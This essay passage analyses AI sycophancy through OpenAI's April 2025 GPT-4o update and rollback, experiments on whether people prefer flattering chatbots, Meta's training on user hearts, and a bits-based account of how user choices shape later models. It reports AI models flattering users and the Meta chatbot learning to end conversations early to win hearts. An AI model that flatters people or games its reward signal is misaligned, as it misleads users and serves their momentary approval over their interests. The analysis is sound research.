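OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

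For example, suppose the original reward falls by 0.20 points for each standard deviation of flattery in a reply, and each of three changes adds back 0.08. Any one change still leaves a penalty of 0.12 points, but all three together turn it into a reward of 0.04, so training starts to favor flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

OpenAI did test the combined update before launch, in three main ways that bear on its behavior.

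| Test | What it recorded | Ordering it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed tasks, including math, coding and chat | Parts of the designer's objective | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Mostly momentary preferences | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | The designer's objective, as staff understood it | Some thought it felt slightly off |

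OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-launch evaluations tracked it. OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' unease outweighed good scores and happy users. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

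Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. The people who knew the designer's objective best had only a vague worry in OpenAI's account, while in The Decoder's they objected clearly and management put users' momentary preferences ahead of their objection.

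OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is plausible, but users complained within days, so the A/B test may have measured even momentary preferences poorly. People may enjoy one flattering reply but be irritated by the tenth. OpenAI published no figures that would settle this.

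### Do people prefer replies that serve them worse?

Besides their experiment on real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues ran two in which they asked 1,605 people to imagine being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict, and then wrote to the other person. After the disapproving reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after the affirming one. Across all three experiments, published in *Science* in 2026, people rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality.

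But these experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so disapproval might have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral chatbot by removing validating language from its replies in a second step. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Blame differs from willingness to apologize, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that the measured effect of sycophancy depends on what it is compared with.

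Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants each discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots (one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging) in random order, then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

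Another of their experiments followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one. Yet they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. Still, it suggests that a chatbot can get higher ratings for each conversation while harming something else people care about.

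Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less reason to worry. They gave each of 1,510 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to support their leaning.

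The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot favored the user's leaning in 77% of the considerations it raised, and it had no clear effect on the gap between the two groups compared with no chatbot. People found it slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference was only marginally significant.

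These results can both be true if people like flattery only up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with neutrality, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with even more sycophancy. The difference in settings may also matter, since a person describing a family quarrel may want sympathy more than someone working out a tax bill does. Even if people's liking for flattery peaks, a reward model could learn from ordinary replies that more flattery is better and keep rewarding it past the peak, as reward models do with length.

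Another problem is that real users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that could lead them to believe something false, or in which they handed a moral judgment or personal decision to the AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who's in Charge?* by using AI to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

Ratings were well below average, however, when a conversation showed that the person had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI wrote and regretting it. Ratings stayed above average when people had come to believe something false. A rating can therefore reflect a person's considered interests, but only if the person discovers the harm and comes back to rate the conversation. The study is observational, so it can't show how the same people would have rated different replies.

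### Scoring by the designer's objective

An auditor who scored the April update by OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) would not need to guess what each user wanted. The document is public and fairly stable. The April 11 version lists three goals: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI's "license to operate". The October 27 version keeps all three. The document is therefore easier to use for comparing a model's behavior before and after an update than a user's momentary preferences, which can change within one conversation.

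A company can publish an objective without testing for it, as the missing sycophancy evaluation shows. According to the October version, OpenAI's production models do not yet fully follow it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that whoever has the highest authority under the document can change the other rules, so its stability also depends on the company.

The third goal protects OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which only sometimes helps users. Managers may also act on a different objective from the published one. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, and the April version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The update looked like a success by return rates, even though it was a failure by the Model Spec. Companies, like people, have stated and revealed preferences, and outsiders can usually audit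 only the stated ones.

The written objective can also be too vague to rank two answers. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. Suppose a user says she is going to quit her job. ChatGPT could help her write the resignation letter, list the risks, or ask what has gone wrong at work. All three replies fit the description. A fourth reply, calling her a genius for quitting, clearly ranks last under the designer's objective. If the four replies are equally likely by default and the first three are unranked, each of those three scores between 0.42 and 2 bits. She gets credit for avoiding the fourth reply, but the designer's objective is too vague to measure her choice among the other three.

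A more serious objection is that this ordering treats disagreement with the designer as error. Suppose the designer ranks the engineer's four email drafts in the order plain answer, apology, defense, official letter. The engineer's assistant would send the plain answer unless she intervened, but she sends the apology instead. If the drafts are equally likely by default, her choice lowers the score from 2 bits to 1, so it counts as −1 bit. Her considered interests put the apology first and the plain answer second, so the same choice would count as +1 bit under that ordering. Whenever the AI already finds the designer's favorite answer, a person can score at most 0, by leaving it alone.

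Some people have reasons for choosing agreeable replies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the user discussions it studied, but also found people who defended validating replies by citing principles of psychotherapy. Many used ChatGPT as an accessible source of support. They may be wrong about what helps them, but a designer's preference for a different reply is weak evidence that they are.

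A designer can reply that its objective is to serve users' considered interests. After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. If a designer succeeds at this, its ordering matches the user's, and the person who sends the apology gets credit under both. But then the ordering counts because it is the user's, and the designer's document is only an attempt to describe it. Where the document is wrong, we should score by the user's considered interests.

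Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect substitute for considered interests. In the three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so asking them about it later would not necessarily have exposed a problem.

One objective also has to cover many people. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and planned to let them choose among several. This choice would let users correct the designer's mistakes about them, but it would also give their momentary preferences more influence again. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave participants such a choice, most chose sycophancy.

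### How users' choices enter the next model

A user gives a thumbs-up after receiving a reply, so the rating adds no selection bits to that reply. The rating can only affect what the model writes later, if the company trains on it.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in detail for the chatbot Meta AI. Users can mark a reply with a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They then trained a language model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. During training, the model generated four replies at a time and learned from the one that scored highest.

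In a live test, the version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward. Its score on the separate helpfulness reward fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes to people who hadn't finished. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training had rewarded the chatbot for ending conversations.

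An idealized calculation shows what this does to the split between search bits and selection bits. Suppose users always pick the best of four replies by one shared momentary ordering, and the company then trains a new model that writes replies with exactly the probabilities of the picked ones. An unselected reply from the new model is as good, on average, as the best of four from the original. The best of four new replies is therefore like the best of 16 original ones, and after another round of training it is like the best of 64. Keeping the original model as the default throughout gives these scores:

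| Round | Search bits | Selection bits | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.56 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.87 | 55% |
| 3 | 3.43 | 1.97 | 36% |

The users' share falls even though they do the same thing in each round and nobody else has expressed a preference. All the search bits in the third round come from users' picks in the first two. If the company credited users with all 5.40 selection bits from the three rounds and also credited the model with 3.43 search bits, it would count those 3.43 bits twice.

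The 36% is the right figure for how much the third round's picks add to what the model would do without them, while the share of the result that came from users' preferences is 100%. The 100% belongs to users as a group, since any one person's contribution is tiny. In Meta's training data, for example, a single heart was one of about 100,000. If someone's tastes differ from the majority's, the search bits from other people's picks may also count against her when the options are ranked by her own preferences.

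Real training is less direct than this. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts. The prompts were designed to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot, such as a direct verdict when a user asks it to make a value judgment for them. Using this model to pick the best of up to 32 replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, even though users had given such conversations better ratings than average. Chatbots also don't seem to be getting steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that all were sycophantic on average, but found no significant upward trend since 2024. Companies can evidently collect approval ratings without letting them dominate the reward.

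When users' choices do shape the next model, they also affect what later users can achieve by choosing. Suppose everyone in the first round picked the most flattering of four replies and the company trained on those picks as before. A new user, having thought it over, wants as little flattery as possible. If she chose from four of the original model's replies, the least flattering would on average be more flattering than only 20% of that model's output. If she chose from four of the new model's replies, the least flattering would on average be more flattering than 62% of the original model's output.

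If less flattering replies rank higher and the original model is still the default, her pick from the new model adds only 0.39 bits, and the reply she gets scores 0.69 bits below a random draw from the original. If the company makes the new model the default, her pick adds 1.56 bits, the same as it would have before the retraining. She then looks as influential as before because the count no longer includes the flattery that earlier users' picks added.
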